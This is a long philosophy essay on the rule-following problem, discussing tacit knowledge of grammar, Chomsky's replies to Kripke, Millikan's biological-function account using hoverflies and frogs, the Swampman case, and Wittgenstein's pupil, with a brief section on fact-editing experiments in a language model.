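Gareth Evans gave such an account in 1981, using a toy language of a hundred sentences. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O", and each sentence combines one predicate with one name. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means *bald* and "G" means *happy*, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

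We could describe this language with a hundred separate rules, one for each sentence. Or we could use twenty-one:

- ten rules for names, such as "'a' stands for John"
- ten rules for predicates, such as "'F' is true of whatever is bald"
- one rule for combining them, on which a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name stands for

Both sets of rules give every sentence the same meaning. Evans proposed that to know a set of rules tacitly is to have a set of dispositions to judge what whole sentences mean, one for each expression that has its own rule. Each disposition had to involve a single underlying state that helps to explain all the judgements it covers. This is stricter than the simple conditional analysis, on which two people with the same responses have the same dispositions. Wright (1986) points out in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that the right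 form for the theory then depends on the causal structure of physical states, presumably in the brain.

The difference affects how a speaker learns the language and how she loses it. Suppose Leila has learned "Fa" and "Gb" and now hears "Ga" for the first time. If she has a state for each word, she can work out that it means John is happy, but if she has a state for each sentence, what she has learned doesn't help her understand it. Now suppose she knows the whole language and an injury destroys one of her states. If she has a state for each sentence, she loses one sentence. If she has a state for each word, she loses ten sentences by forgetting "a", and would lose nineteen by forgetting both "a" and "F".

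Another version has twenty rules. It has no separate rule for combining words because each predicate rule covers that too, as in "a sentence made of 'F' and a name is true if whatever the name stands for is bald". Martin Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether a five per cent difference can matter. On the causal approach it can, because if one state in Leila's brain does all the combining, damage to it could leave her knowing every word but unable to understand any sentence.

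Davies turned Evans's idea into a general condition on causes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his 1990 version, which has three parts:

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs of the system represent something, so we can describe patterns in what they mean.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several steps from input to output share such a pattern, one mechanism is a common cause of all of them.
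- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs in the pattern share some physical property, and this property is what brings the common mechanism into play.

The ten sentences containing "a" each lead Leila to a judgement about John. If the same mechanism produces all ten judgements, she tacitly knows the rule for "a". If a separate mechanism produces each one, she only conforms to the rule.

This is a good answer to Quine. It explains how Leila could resemble one group of Danish children and not the other without having seen a grammar book, and it makes clear what kind of evidence would be relevant. It also distinguishes her from the cyclist, unless each part of the equations corresponds to some part of the cyclist's brain.

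Finding the evidence for a real language is much harder. Scholz recounts an early attempt in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply*. Psychologists assumed that a listener applies the rules of the grammar one by one, and that each application takes a fixed amount of time. In the grammar of the day, "Ben is liked by Nancy" needed one more rule than "Nancy likes Ben", so it should have taken longer to understand. Some early experiments supported this, but later ones found no correlation between the number of rules applied and the time people took. Linguists responded by assuming a looser relation between the grammar and the procedure listeners use.

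Scholz objects that many different procedures, with different timings, are then compatible with the same grammar. It is no longer clear what it means for Leila to use the grammar as well as the procedure. Davies's condition suggests that she uses a grammar if her procedure contains a common cause for each of the grammar's rules, however long each one takes to operate. Two grammars might both meet this condition, but many others would not, so Quine would still be wrong to think that every grammar that fits her has an equal claim to be the one she uses.

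### Causes and correctness

Suppose Leila mishears her first lesson in Evans's language and takes "a" to stand for Jack. A single state now causes her to misunderstand ten sentences. By Davies's test, she tacitly knows the rule that "a" stands for Jack. Her teachers use "a" for John, so she is mistaken about their language, but we can't find that out from the causes of her judgements. If one habit explains all of Owen's lost carries, he passes the test too, and the rule he tacitly knows is carry-free addition.

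The finitude objection applies here too. Suppose a grammar agrees with English except that it reverses the word order of every sentence more than a billion words long. Leila will never get to the end of such a sentence. The mechanisms that produce her judgements are common causes of all the judgements she can make, and those judgements fit both grammars. Evans and Davies can distinguish two sets of rules that agree about every sentence, provided that they derive the sentences differently, but not two sets that disagree only about sentences too long for her mechanisms to process.

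Kripke drew attention to this problem for linguistics in two footnotes to his 1982 book. In one, he warns that we cannot use competence to explain what following a rule is, because linguists define competence in terms of following rules. In the other, he writes that Chomsky's linguistics "seems to give an explanation of the type Wittgenstein would not permit", since it explains a speaker's sentences by her grasp of rules that generate infinitely many of them. Kripke also found one of Chomsky's views congenial to Wittgenstein. Chomsky thinks children extend a few examples to new sentences as they do because of the kind of creature they are, and that no prior necessity makes them do so.

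Chomsky called Kripke's challenge the most interesting general criticism of his programme and answered it at length in *Knowledge of Language* (1986). He claims there that a grammar describes a speaker's state and prescribes nothing. The rules of Jones's language, he writes, "entail nothing about what Jones ought to do". Jones may have a reason not to observe them, but they would still be his rules. Much of Chomsky's answer concerns whether someone can follow rules that no community shares, which a later section discusses along with Wittgenstein's pupil.

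Chomsky gives the example of a child who says "sleeped". We tell her it is wrong, but for Chomsky this means only that her rule differs from that of the adults around her. His other example is an adult Irishman who says "There himself goes down the road". We do not correct him, because he speaks a different dialect, and one dialect is no more correct than another, just as English is no more correct than French.

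Scholz thinks Chomsky has answered the wrong question, because a linguist can describe rules neutrally even though the rules themselves set a standard of correctness. Similarly, an anthropologist who describes a society's moral code isn't telling anyone how to behave, but the code still permits some actions and forbids others. If a child's rule for the past tense is to add "-d" to the verb, "sleeped" is correct by that rule and "slept" is not. Chomsky needs such a standard too, because if Leila's performance couldn't fall short of one, her competence would be no different from whatever she happens to say.

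As Scholz reads him, Chomsky also replies that facts about internal rules are basic facts that nothing else explains. She rejects this reply too, because it fits badly with his view that linguistics is part of natural science and makes it hard to say how a psychologist could test which rules someone uses.

I think Scholz is right about the standard, but Chomsky can accept this and keep most of his position. As we saw with Ruth, many philosophers hold that a word's meaning sorts uses into correct and incorrect without creating any obligation. Chomsky can likewise say that Leila's grammar sorts strings of words into sentences and non-sentences, and that she ought to produce only the sentences if she wants to speak her own dialect. This would answer the normativity objection but not the finitude problem, because something must still determine which strings her grammar allows.

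McNally and McNally (2012), in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, press that point with their own example. In Chomsky's later theory, every child is born with the same general principles, some of which have settings that experience fixes. One setting determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Suppose a man whose English has always been normal suddenly says "I the book to John gave" and insists that he is speaking as he always has. Perhaps he set his grammar to put the verb first except when talking about books. McNally and McNally argue that all of Chomsky's evidence for the normal setting is equally evidence for the deviant one. They conclude that if any utterance could be correct by some private setting, the idea of correctness loses its meaning.

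This argument is too quick for the case McNally and McNally describe. A grammar with an exception for books needs something in the speaker's brain that detects talk of books and reverses the word order. Chomsky can treat this as a hypothesis about causes, which injuries, experiments or a good enough brain scan could support or refute, just as they could show whether someone had a hundred states or twenty-one. The argument is much stronger against a setting that changes only after a billion words, since a brain could have that setting without containing anything extra that ever operates. McNally and McNally themselves say it would be hasty to conclude that Wittgenstein's arguments undermine Chomsky's project.

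### What it is to break a rule of grammar

If Chomsky is right, Leila breaks a rule of her grammar only when something interferes with her competence. She breaks one, for example, when the nearby word "table" distracts her and she says "The letters on the table is for you." A child who says "sleeped" breaks no rule of her own grammar. A stroke might permanently change Leila's grammar. We could then call her speech unusual, or an effect of illness, but it would be correct by her new rules.

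Even Leila's slip counts as a slip only if we can separate her competence from what interferes with it. Handfield and Bird saw no easy way to do this for Saul's arithmetic, but linguists may find it easier. Cain defends Chomsky by treating the language faculty as a distinct mechanism in the brain, comparable to the heart. The heart is a heart because of its connections to the rest of the body, but once we have found it, we can study how it works largely on its own. If the language faculty is like that, linguists can say that Leila's memory and attention lie outside it, and that they did not draw this boundary to get the grammar they wanted.

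Guardo's question about privilege still applies. Leila's speech depends on her language faculty, her memory and her attention, and we can ask why her language faculty alone should set the standard. Chomsky can answer that "grammatical for Leila" is his term for what that faculty generates. He is free to define the term this way, and the definition may pick out something important. But it doesn't explain why departing from what the faculty generates is a *mistake*, when departing from her usual heart rate is not. Cain doesn't try to answer Kripke's general scepticism. He assumes that people mean things and judge sentences correctly, reasoning that doubt about this would be a problem for everyone, not just linguists.

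Leila's rules also don't guide her in the way "add 2" guides Ruth. Evans stressed that a state of this kind is cut off from the rest of what a person thinks. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use the belief to avoid the mushroom, to warn a friend or to murder an enemy. Leila's state for "a" only helps her understand sentences containing "a". For the same reason, Evans thought, it makes no sense to explain a mistake of hers by saying that she knew the rule but wasn't thinking of it, though we do explain Ruth's mistake that way when she writes 15 after 12.

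Some philosophers think that this gap is narrower than it looks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel observed that people who hear a good statement of a grammatical rule often recognise it as what they have been doing all along. He compared them to a patient in psychoanalysis who comes to acknowledge a motive "from the inside". This happens with simple rules, such as putting "big" before "red" in "a big red ball". Stephen Stich doubted that it could happen with most of the rules linguists propose, which are too abstract and technical. Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, explores the possibility that rules can guide a speaker normatively even though she has no access to them. Leila does at least notice her mistakes and try to correct them. But she can react this way without knowing why, and something would still have to explain why mistakes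 trigger the reaction.

### Changing a fact inside a language model

Davies developed his condition with artificial neural networks in mind and concluded that many of them fail it. Such a network has no list of rules. It turns inputs into outputs through a very large number of connections, whose strengths it acquires in training. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses the standard view that a grammar may describe an idealised part of what a network does, but that the network does not do it by knowing the grammar, even tacitly.

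Davies's own reason concerned syntactic structure. For one mechanism to handle every input about coffee, those inputs must share a physical property. But in these networks, "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". Without a shared property, nothing activates the same mechanism each time.

Budding argues that this requirement is too strict for language models. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding proposes that similar lists are enough, as long as their similarity leads the model to process the inputs in the same way. She tries to determine whether it does from experiments by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model.

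Meng and his colleagues first looked for where the model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece until the answer came back. Restoring the activity in certain middle layers mattered most. They then rewrote one stored association so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new answer when the question was reworded, and its answers about other things mostly didn't change. When they changed the location to Berlin instead, the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

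The reasoning is the same as with Leila's forgetting "a". If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would have left the others unchanged. Budding takes the result as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She acknowledges that some edits failed to spread and others affected unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing method may not show where a fact is stored, and several layers may contribute. Budding also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word for what the model has.

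The experiment is not evidence about correctness, however, because the edited model satisfies Davies's condition about as well as the original did. A common cause now leads the model from many different questions to the answer "Rome", as one had led it to "Paris" before the edit. The condition also doesn't explain why the stored state is about the Eiffel Tower. This remains true even if, as someone could reply, a false belief is still a belief about the Eiffel Tower and the condition was only meant to identify what the model has stored. Budding takes the semantic description of the inputs and outputs from the ordinary conventions of English. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain how a model works, but it makes the account non-reductive.

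Causal systematicity does not settle which rule a system's answers should be judged by. Budding describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in its data. Because one mechanism produced all those correct answers, the classifier was causally systematic relative to the pattern "picture of a horse, answer 'horse'". It was equally systematic relative to the pattern "picture with a watermark, answer 'horse'". If it answers "horse" to a watermarked picture of a car, it has either misapplied a rule about horses or correctly applied a rule about watermarks. Its causal structure shows that the watermark produced the answer, but we call the answer a mistake because the people who trained the classifier wanted it to recognise horses.

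## A hoverfly that chases the wrong target

We could call the classifier's answer a mistake because the people who trained it wanted it to recognise horses, but nobody trained the hoverfly. Males of many hoverfly species hover in one spot for much of the day, ready to dart after passing females, but they also dart after pebbles, distant birds and midges. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that the male isn't supposed to chase these things, even though he is disposed to, and that the history of his species makes this true. She thinks a more complicated version of the same account explains how people follow rules, including the rule for addition.

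### How the male turns

A female cruises at about 8 metres per second, so a male who flew to where he saw her would arrive after she had gone. He turns onto a course that should meet hers and accelerates along it. Two biologists, on whose work Millikan relies, found that the size of his turn depends on the position and speed of the image on his retina:

- turn = *a* − *v*/10 ± 180°
- *a* is the angle between the image and the centre of his view, in degrees
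- *v* is the speed at which that angle is changing, in degrees per second

Suppose a female appears 60° to his right, and her image is moving further right at 100° per second. Since 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, he turns 130° to the left, which points him almost directly away from her. Males first notice a female at about 0.7 metres, and at that distance an image speed of 100° per second means that she is moving sideways at only 1.2 metres per second. She is therefore flying almost straight towards him and is about to pass close by. His new heading is within about a degree or two of her course. She overtakes him, he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second per second, and he catches up with her after about half a second.

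The formula works only for objects with a female's size and speed. A large object far away can make the same image as a small one nearby, and the male always turns as if he had seen a female at 0.7 metres. If the object is a distant bird, his course probably won't meet it.

### What he does and what he is supposed to do

Millikan compares three rules that might describe the male. The "proximal" rule is to turn by the formula. The "distal" rule is "If you see a female, catch it." The "overkill rule" is to dart after anything that takes up about half a degree of his view. A healthy male conforms to the overkill rule very reliably but often fails to conform to the distal one, because the wind is too strong or the female flies at an unusual speed. If we went by his dispositions, we would have to say he follows the overkill rule.

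Millikan asks instead why there are male hoverflies with this mechanism. Their ancestors had offspring because they caught females, and they caught females because they turned according to the formula. Chasing pebbles produced no offspring. She concludes that turning according to the formula and catching females are biological purposes of the male, but that chasing everything of a certain apparent size is not.

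Other philosophers call such purposes biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Karen Neander's definition. Roughly, the function of a part of an organism is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because the noise did not help the organism's ancestors reproduce.

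A part can have a function that it cannot perform. A blind hoverfly has no disposition to turn according to the formula, but by this definition his turning mechanism still has the function of making him do so. A part can also have a function that it rarely performs successfully, as a sperm's tail has the function of getting the sperm to an ovum even though hardly any sperm reach one.

This gives Millikan an advantage over Warren, whose standard was what someone does in the great majority of normal situations, meaning those in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved. Pebbles and birds were presumably around while hoverflies evolved, so a male regularly chases them in normal situations, and Warren's test would count this as correct. Millikan's standard depends on which past behaviour succeeded, however rare it was, so it can count these chases as mistakes even though they are regular.

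However, a male who chases a pebble doesn't break the rule "If you see a female, catch it", because that rule concerns only females. Millikan's broader theory of representation explains why he is still in error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a signal from one part of an animal to another represents whatever must be true for the receiving part to do its job as it did in the past. Signals from the male's eyes to his flight muscles led to offspring only when there was a female to catch. On this view, the signals mean that a female is there, so a signal triggered by a pebble is false. His eyes and muscles are working properly, so this is an error without a malfunction, which Stabler's account of machines could not provide.

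### Rules that no ancestor followed

Millikan uses an example based on experiments with rats to connect the male hoverfly's inherited formula to addition, which nobody inherits. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse any food with the same taste. It won't avoid food that merely looks the same, or the place where it ate. The rat therefore seems to have an inborn mechanism whose function is to make it conform to a general rule against eating anything with a taste that illness has followed.

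Suppose a rat eats soap and falls ill. The general rule and this fact about its past together imply that the rat should not eat anything that tastes like soap. Avoiding that taste is now one of its biological purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The hoverfly's turn of 130° is similar, since perhaps no male has ever seen an image at exactly 60° moving at exactly 100° per second. Millikan also describes a circus poodle riding a bicycle. None of the poodle's ancestors cycled, but it balances on purpose because it learned to do so through mechanisms whose function is to get dogs their dinner.

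In Ruth's case, Millikan starts from the regress in which every instruction needs another instruction for interpreting it. Some of Ruth's purposes must therefore guide her without being represented in words or images, and Millikan thinks these are biological purposes. Otherwise, she argues, the system of belief, desire and intention would produce our actions only as a by-product of something that evolved for another reason, and it is hard to see what that reason could be. So there must be inborn principles of learning that, combined with ordinary arithmetic lessons, give Ruth the purpose of adding. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover these principles.

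We can derive "avoid the taste of soap" because we know the rat's general rule, but nobody has stated the human rule from which "add" is supposed to follow. Until someone does, we can't check that the rule yields addition rather than some other function.

Owen never carries when he adds. According to Millikan, the rat acquires the purpose of avoiding soap even if soap is harmless and an infection made it ill. Similarly, if Owen's first lessons were bad enough, his learning mechanisms may have worked properly and given him the purpose of adding without carrying. By that standard, 28 is the correct answer to 19 + 19. But the habit would also have a larger purpose, such as finding out how many marbles there are, and by that standard 28 is wrong. Millikan can accept both verdicts, just as she can say that a hoverfly chasing a pebble conforms to one rule but fails to achieve what the rule is for.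 She still has to say which purpose determines what Owen means by "+". She holds that people with the same mental equipment and the same training mean the same by "plus", which settles the matter if Owen had the same lessons as everyone else and misunderstood them.

### The quoverfly

Past chases are finite in number, so a hoverfly version of quus will fit them. Suppose no male has ever met a female whose image moved clockwise across his eye at 500° to 510° per second. Then every successful chase in history fits Millikan's "quoverfly rule", which is to do nothing in that range and turn by the formula at every other speed.

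Millikan replies that conforming to the quoverfly rule does not explain why the males' ancestors caught females. We can drop the rule's exception without weakening the explanation, so the exception is not part of it. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red.

She then supposes that all males have a blind spot that stops them reacting to those speeds. Their dispositions now fit the quoverfly rule exactly, but staying put at those speeds never helped an ancestor to mate, so it is still not what they are supposed to do. If the argument works, it answers the finitude objection as well as the error objection. Ruth's inability to take in numbers from *N* upwards would be a blind spot, and her rule would still cover those numbers.

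Millikan admits she is assuming that the quoverfly rule really is the simpler rule with a complication added. This assumption depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties, like the one Lewis used to favour addition over quus. Boghossian doubted that the distinction applies to mathematical functions. His doubt has little force against the hoverfly example, because angles and speeds appear in physical laws, but it matters again when Millikan turns to "plus".

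Her argument also leaves open the possibility that the rule covers only speeds the male's ancestors met, and that there is nothing he is supposed to do at other speeds. The exception at 505° per second explains none of the past successes, but neither does the formula's holding at that speed, since no male has ever used it there.

Millikan can answer that functions must extend beyond past cases, because otherwise a male would have no purpose whenever the exact angle and speed were new. The purpose of catching females also helps to fill the gap, because at 505° per second following the formula would still send him after the female, while doing nothing would let her go. These answers are good for a gap in the middle of a range, but less convincing for Ruth's sums from *N* upwards, where no answer could serve any purpose of hers.

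### The frog's many targets

Feser's claim that selection could always have favoured another program with the same survival value has a more familiar version that doesn't involve enormous numbers. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and so catches flies. Jerry Fodor imagined a habitat in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Whenever snapping at one helped a frog to survive, so did snapping at the other. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it has made a mistake if its function is to catch flies, but not if its function is to catch small, dark, moving things.

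In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor accepts for the sake of argument that catching flies is an adaptation, but denies that this settles what it is an adaptation *for*. He compares "selected for" with "believes that". Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although they are the same planet. Similarly, a mechanism could be for catching flies without being for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if all and only the flies are ambient black nuisances. So we need a fact about selection that favours one description over the other.

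The most common reply by far, according to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, is that selection has a definite target. The distinction in the title comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who illustrated it with a toy in which balls drop through a series of sieves. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. The toy selects *for* smallness, which happens to coincide with greenness.

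However, several properties of the flies had effects. The frog snapped at them because they were small, dark and moving, and it survived because they were nourishing. Sober's distinction rules out properties that had no effect, but it rules out neither of these, and it still wouldn't if the frog's habitat contained plenty of small, dark, moving things that were not flies.

Neander and Millikan choose between them in opposite ways:

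| | What the frog's signal represents | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no error |
| Millikan | frog food | error |

Neander reasons that natural selection can only have favoured sensitivities that frogs had. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value, so detecting nutritional value cannot be one of its functions. Frogs can still make visual mistakes on her account, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand. But if we apply her principle to the hoverfly, a male that sees a pebble makes no visual mistake, because a small thing is moving past him.

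Millikan's reason is that the tongue does its job only when there is food. Critics object that by this reasoning the signal should mean much more. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, so perhaps the signal also means that the food carries no disease. Neander avoids this problem, since frogs can't see infections.

*Darwin and Disjunction* uses foraging theory, the study of how animals find food, to answer Fodor. It argues that an inner state counts as the solution to a problem posed by selection only under particular descriptions, and that biologists could not state their generalisations otherwise. That is a good reason to think that the choice of description matters. But Neander appeals to scientists too, and says that those who explain how frogs see need the description "small, dark and moving". The right description may therefore depend on what the scientist is trying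 to explain.

Bergman argued in 2021 that we can accept some indeterminacy here. The content of the frog's signal may be unsettled, much as it is unsettled how few hairs make a man bald, and Bergman sees good reasons to think that the problem doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires. This seems right for frogs, since it matters little which content the signal has. The problem would be more serious if it arose for Ruth. While she was learning to add, giving the sum almost always meant giving the answer her teacher approved of. If an overbearing teacher insists that 19 + 19 is 28, the first purpose requires her to write 38 and the second requires 28. Millikan could say that Ruth has both purposes, as the poodle has the purposes of balancing and of getting its dinner. But Ruth's further purpose would then be pleasing the teacher, as the poodle's is getting dinner, and pleasing the teacher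 can't be what makes an answer to a sum correct.

### A man made by lightning

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by his words, because he had never learned them. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, but she put more weight on its lack of ancestors.

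If we ask Swampman for 68 + 57, he says 125. Millikan (2014) argues in *On Swampkinds* that no part of such a creature functions properly or improperly, because no part of him is there as a result of what earlier copies did. Nothing makes one use of his brain correct and another incorrect, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and Millikan infers that he doesn't think at all. His answer of 125 would then be neither right nor wrong. Many people find this hard to believe, since Davidson would have given the same answer a moment earlier by the same movements of his brain and mouth.

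Millikan answers that Swampman is a different kind of thing from us. We can learn about people in general by studying a few of them, because people inherit copies of the same stock of genes and natural selection removes harmful changes. Swampman was not copied from anyone, so facts about humans in general give us no grounds for expecting anything of him, though we can predict what he will do if we know that he matches Davidson.

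She and Neander also compare thought with water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H<sub>2</sub>O, but they were imagining something impossible. A Swampman with thoughts might be impossible in the same way, even if we can easily imagine him. The comparison is not exact, because being H<sub>2</sub>O explains how a sample of water behaves now, while Swampman behaves just like Davidson without sharing his history. A defender can reply that history instead explains why brains and sense organs that evolved separately have so many features in common.

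David Papineau argues instead that teleological theories, which explain content in terms of functions, describe what thoughts are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if a merely possible creature could have thoughts without a history. Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that anyone who allows this has given up the claim to have *reduced* thought to function.

Other philosophers keep functions but drop the requirement of a long history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Nicholas Shea counts contributions that a trait has already made to its owner's survival, so Swampman's traits would acquire functions as they helped him survive. Millikan objects that definitions without history deal badly with things that cannot perform their functions. Nanay's definition can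 cover a blind eye, since seeing would help its owner, but it needs some limit to avoid counting every useful thing an organ might do as one of its functions.

Boghossian and Hattiangadi were left with the possibility that two people could match in every physical respect and still mean different things. On Millikan's account, Davidson and Swampman differ physically, but only in their pasts. A difference in the past is much less mysterious than one with no physical basis, but it is still awkward for anyone who thinks that what a person means helps to cause what he says, because the present state of Swampman's brain is enough to make him say 125.

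### What "supposed to" amounts to

Burgess denies that natural selection can explain what anything is for. He points out that "function" can mean either an activity or a purpose. An artificial heart has a purpose because its inventor gave it one. He argues that if our own hearts are products of evolution, moving blood is an activity of theirs but not their purpose, because no agent intended it. In that case, animals whose hearts moved blood well left more descendants.

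Defenders of biological functions can accept nearly all of this. By "function" they mean an effect that explains why a part is there. A function in this sense is not an intention, and not every activity counts as one, since the heart's thumping doesn't explain why the heart is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they regard these "norms" as descriptive. A part with a function can malfunction, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. This still answers part of Kripke's argument about machines, because history can supply a standard for malfunction without a designer if it favours one program over the others. The examples of the frog and the quoverfly cast doubt on whether it does.

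A function may therefore be enough to make 125 correct, but not to give Ruth an obligation or a reason to say it. Millikan herself describes a rat that has fallen ill after eating corn and will starve unless it eats corn again. The rat refuses the corn, as it is biologically supposed to, and starves.

Functions also do not explain how the rule can be Ruth's own reason for writing 125, since she may know nothing about evolution. Millikan does not claim that they do. She notes that Kripke often seems most troubled that nothing before his mind determines which rule he is following, and says that she will not try to solve that problem, only to show that there is a fact about what he means. Some people ask how we know that we don't in fact mean quus. She replies that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would report it by saying "we all mean plus". This guarantees that Ruth speaks truly when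 she says "I mean plus", but someone who meant quus would also speak truly in saying the same words.

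## A pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, and a parrot that says "green"

Biological functions do not explain how a rule can be Ruth's own reason for an answer. Wittgenstein approaches that question in §185 of the *Philosophical Investigations* through a pupil who seems to have learned to add 2. His teacher asks him to continue past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he is baffled and says that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand "add 2" to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ..."

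If we count 2 as the first term, the two series are:

- for most people, the *n*th term is 2*n*
- for the pupil, the *n*th term is 2*n* up to the 500th, and 4*n* − 1000 from the 501st to the 750th

The 501st term is therefore 1002 for most people and 1004 for the pupil. Unlike a late-diverging quus, this series departs from the usual one at a point anyone can reach, so the pupil's dispositions do distinguish him from Ruth. We can tell from them what he will write next, but not whether the teacher's order required it.

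For the first 500 terms, the pupil and Ruth both conformed to "add 2", so any difference between them up to that point lies in whether the rule guided them. Being guided by the rule can't just mean being convinced that one is going on in the same way, because the pupil is convinced of that too.

### A rule for reading the rule

The teacher might tell the pupil to do the same thing at every step, but the pupil thinks he already has. In *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), Oskari Kuusela draws on Wittgenstein's remark that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven. When someone is adding 2, doing the same thing means doing whatever the rule requires, so an appeal to sameness can't justify one way of following the rule over another. Kuusela directs this against Shaw's appeal to the most regular continuation. Shaw's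 defenders can grant that the word "same" won't persuade the pupil and still hold that 1002 is the more regular continuation, since the formula for the pupil's series has to change after the 500th term.

Suppose the teacher tries again and says that the last digits must run 2, 4, 6, 8, 0 and then start over. The pupil can take this instruction, too, to change at 1000. Whatever she adds, he can fit it to what he wrote. If a rule could guide people only through an interpretation, the result would be a regress:

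1. The words "add 2" guide the pupil only if he interprets them.
2. An interpretation consists of more words, or of a formula or picture, which he could also apply in more than one way.
3. So the interpretation guides him only if he interprets it as well, and the same holds for the next one.

The rule would never be the reason the pupil wrote a numeral. In §201, Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox, that no rule could determine what to do because any action can be made to accord with it. He calls this a misunderstanding. Since people do follow rules, there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. He adds in §202 that following a rule is a practice.

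The pupil and Ruth may each feel that they have no choice about what to write. Wittgenstein had discussed this feeling in §§139–140, using the example of someone who hears the word "cube" and pictures a cube. The picture seems to force her to apply the word to boxes, but with a suitable method of projection it could also stand for a triangular prism. He concludes that the compulsion was psychological rather than logical, since no other use occurred to her but the picture itself did not exclude other uses.

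A stored state can explain psychological compulsion well. Something in Ruth's brain makes 1002 the only numeral that occurs to her, and something in the pupil's brain does the same for 1004. But the teacher is making a claim about logic when she says that if the order was to add 2, then 1002 is the only correct numeral, however strongly anyone is drawn to another.

### The parrot and the bees

A trainer gives a parrot a nut whenever it says "green" at something green, until it does so reliably. Mina, who is three, has learned the same word from her parents. If we show them both a stack of coloured cards, they may be equally good at saying "green" at the green ones, and both have lasting states that dispose them to say it. Most people would say that only Mina has learned what "green" means.

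The rule that green things are to be called "green" plays a part in producing the parrot's behaviour, because the trainer accepts it and gives out nuts accordingly. So we can't explain why the parrot isn't following the rule by saying that the rule plays no such part. The explanation is that someone else accepts the rule, as in Boghossian's example of a woman whose brain a scientist programs.

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Wilfrid Sellars described a case between obeying the rules of a language and merely happening to speak in a way that fits them. If learning a language were learning to obey the rules for its words, a child would already have to understand the language in which those rules are stated, and to learn that language she would need another, and so on.

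Sellars's example of a third possibility is the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar 40° to the right of the sun returns to the hive and waggles along a line 40° to the right of vertical, waggling for longer the further away the nectar is. Its movements fit this pattern because colonies whose bees danced this way found more food, so selection favoured the wiring that produces the dance. But no bee has the pattern in mind. On an account like Millikan's, a bee that waggles at the wrong angle makes an error, so a creature can be subject to a standard without being guided by it.

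Sellars thought that children begin in a similar way. Adults who know the rules train Mina until what she says fits the pattern. She doesn't have to understand the rules for the training to work, which stops the regress. Later she learns to state the rules, use them to criticise other people and teach them to her own children. At the first stage, though, she has nothing that the parrot lacks, so any difference between them must come from the later stage.

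### A sense that the word fits

Hannah Ginsborg answers that Mina is disposed to say "green" at green things and also takes this to be the appropriate thing to say, given how she has used the word before. The parrot says "green" without any view about whether it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, for Ginsborg, Mina's attitude does not depend on having first grasped a rule. A child who has learned to count in twos may insist that 42 belongs after 40, even though she could not say that she is adding anything.

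This would explain how someone can act with understanding without consulting anything. The account is not fully reductive, because Ginsborg takes the "should" in Mina's attitude as basic. But she relies on dispositions to settle which uses are correct, since the correct uses are those the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate.

That makes Ginsborg's account vulnerable to the older objections. Ruth's approvals cover no more cases than her answers do, so they fit addition and a version of quus that differs from it only beyond those cases equally well. Owen approves of 28 every time he checks it on paper. The pupil approves of 1004, so by Ginsborg's test he is correctly following a rule of his own. She could accept that, but then the attitude shows only that he is following some rule, and his dispositions have to determine which one.

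Some critics think the sceptic can reinterpret the attitude itself. As Reiland reports the objection, the sceptic can ask why Mina takes her answer to be correct and not "quorrect", where taking something as quorrect means taking it as correct until a certain date and as not correct afterwards. Ginsborg replies that the concept of correctness is a special case that does not allow such variants. Reiland thinks she needs to say more, and suggests she might argue that the concept is innate and explain why it evolved.

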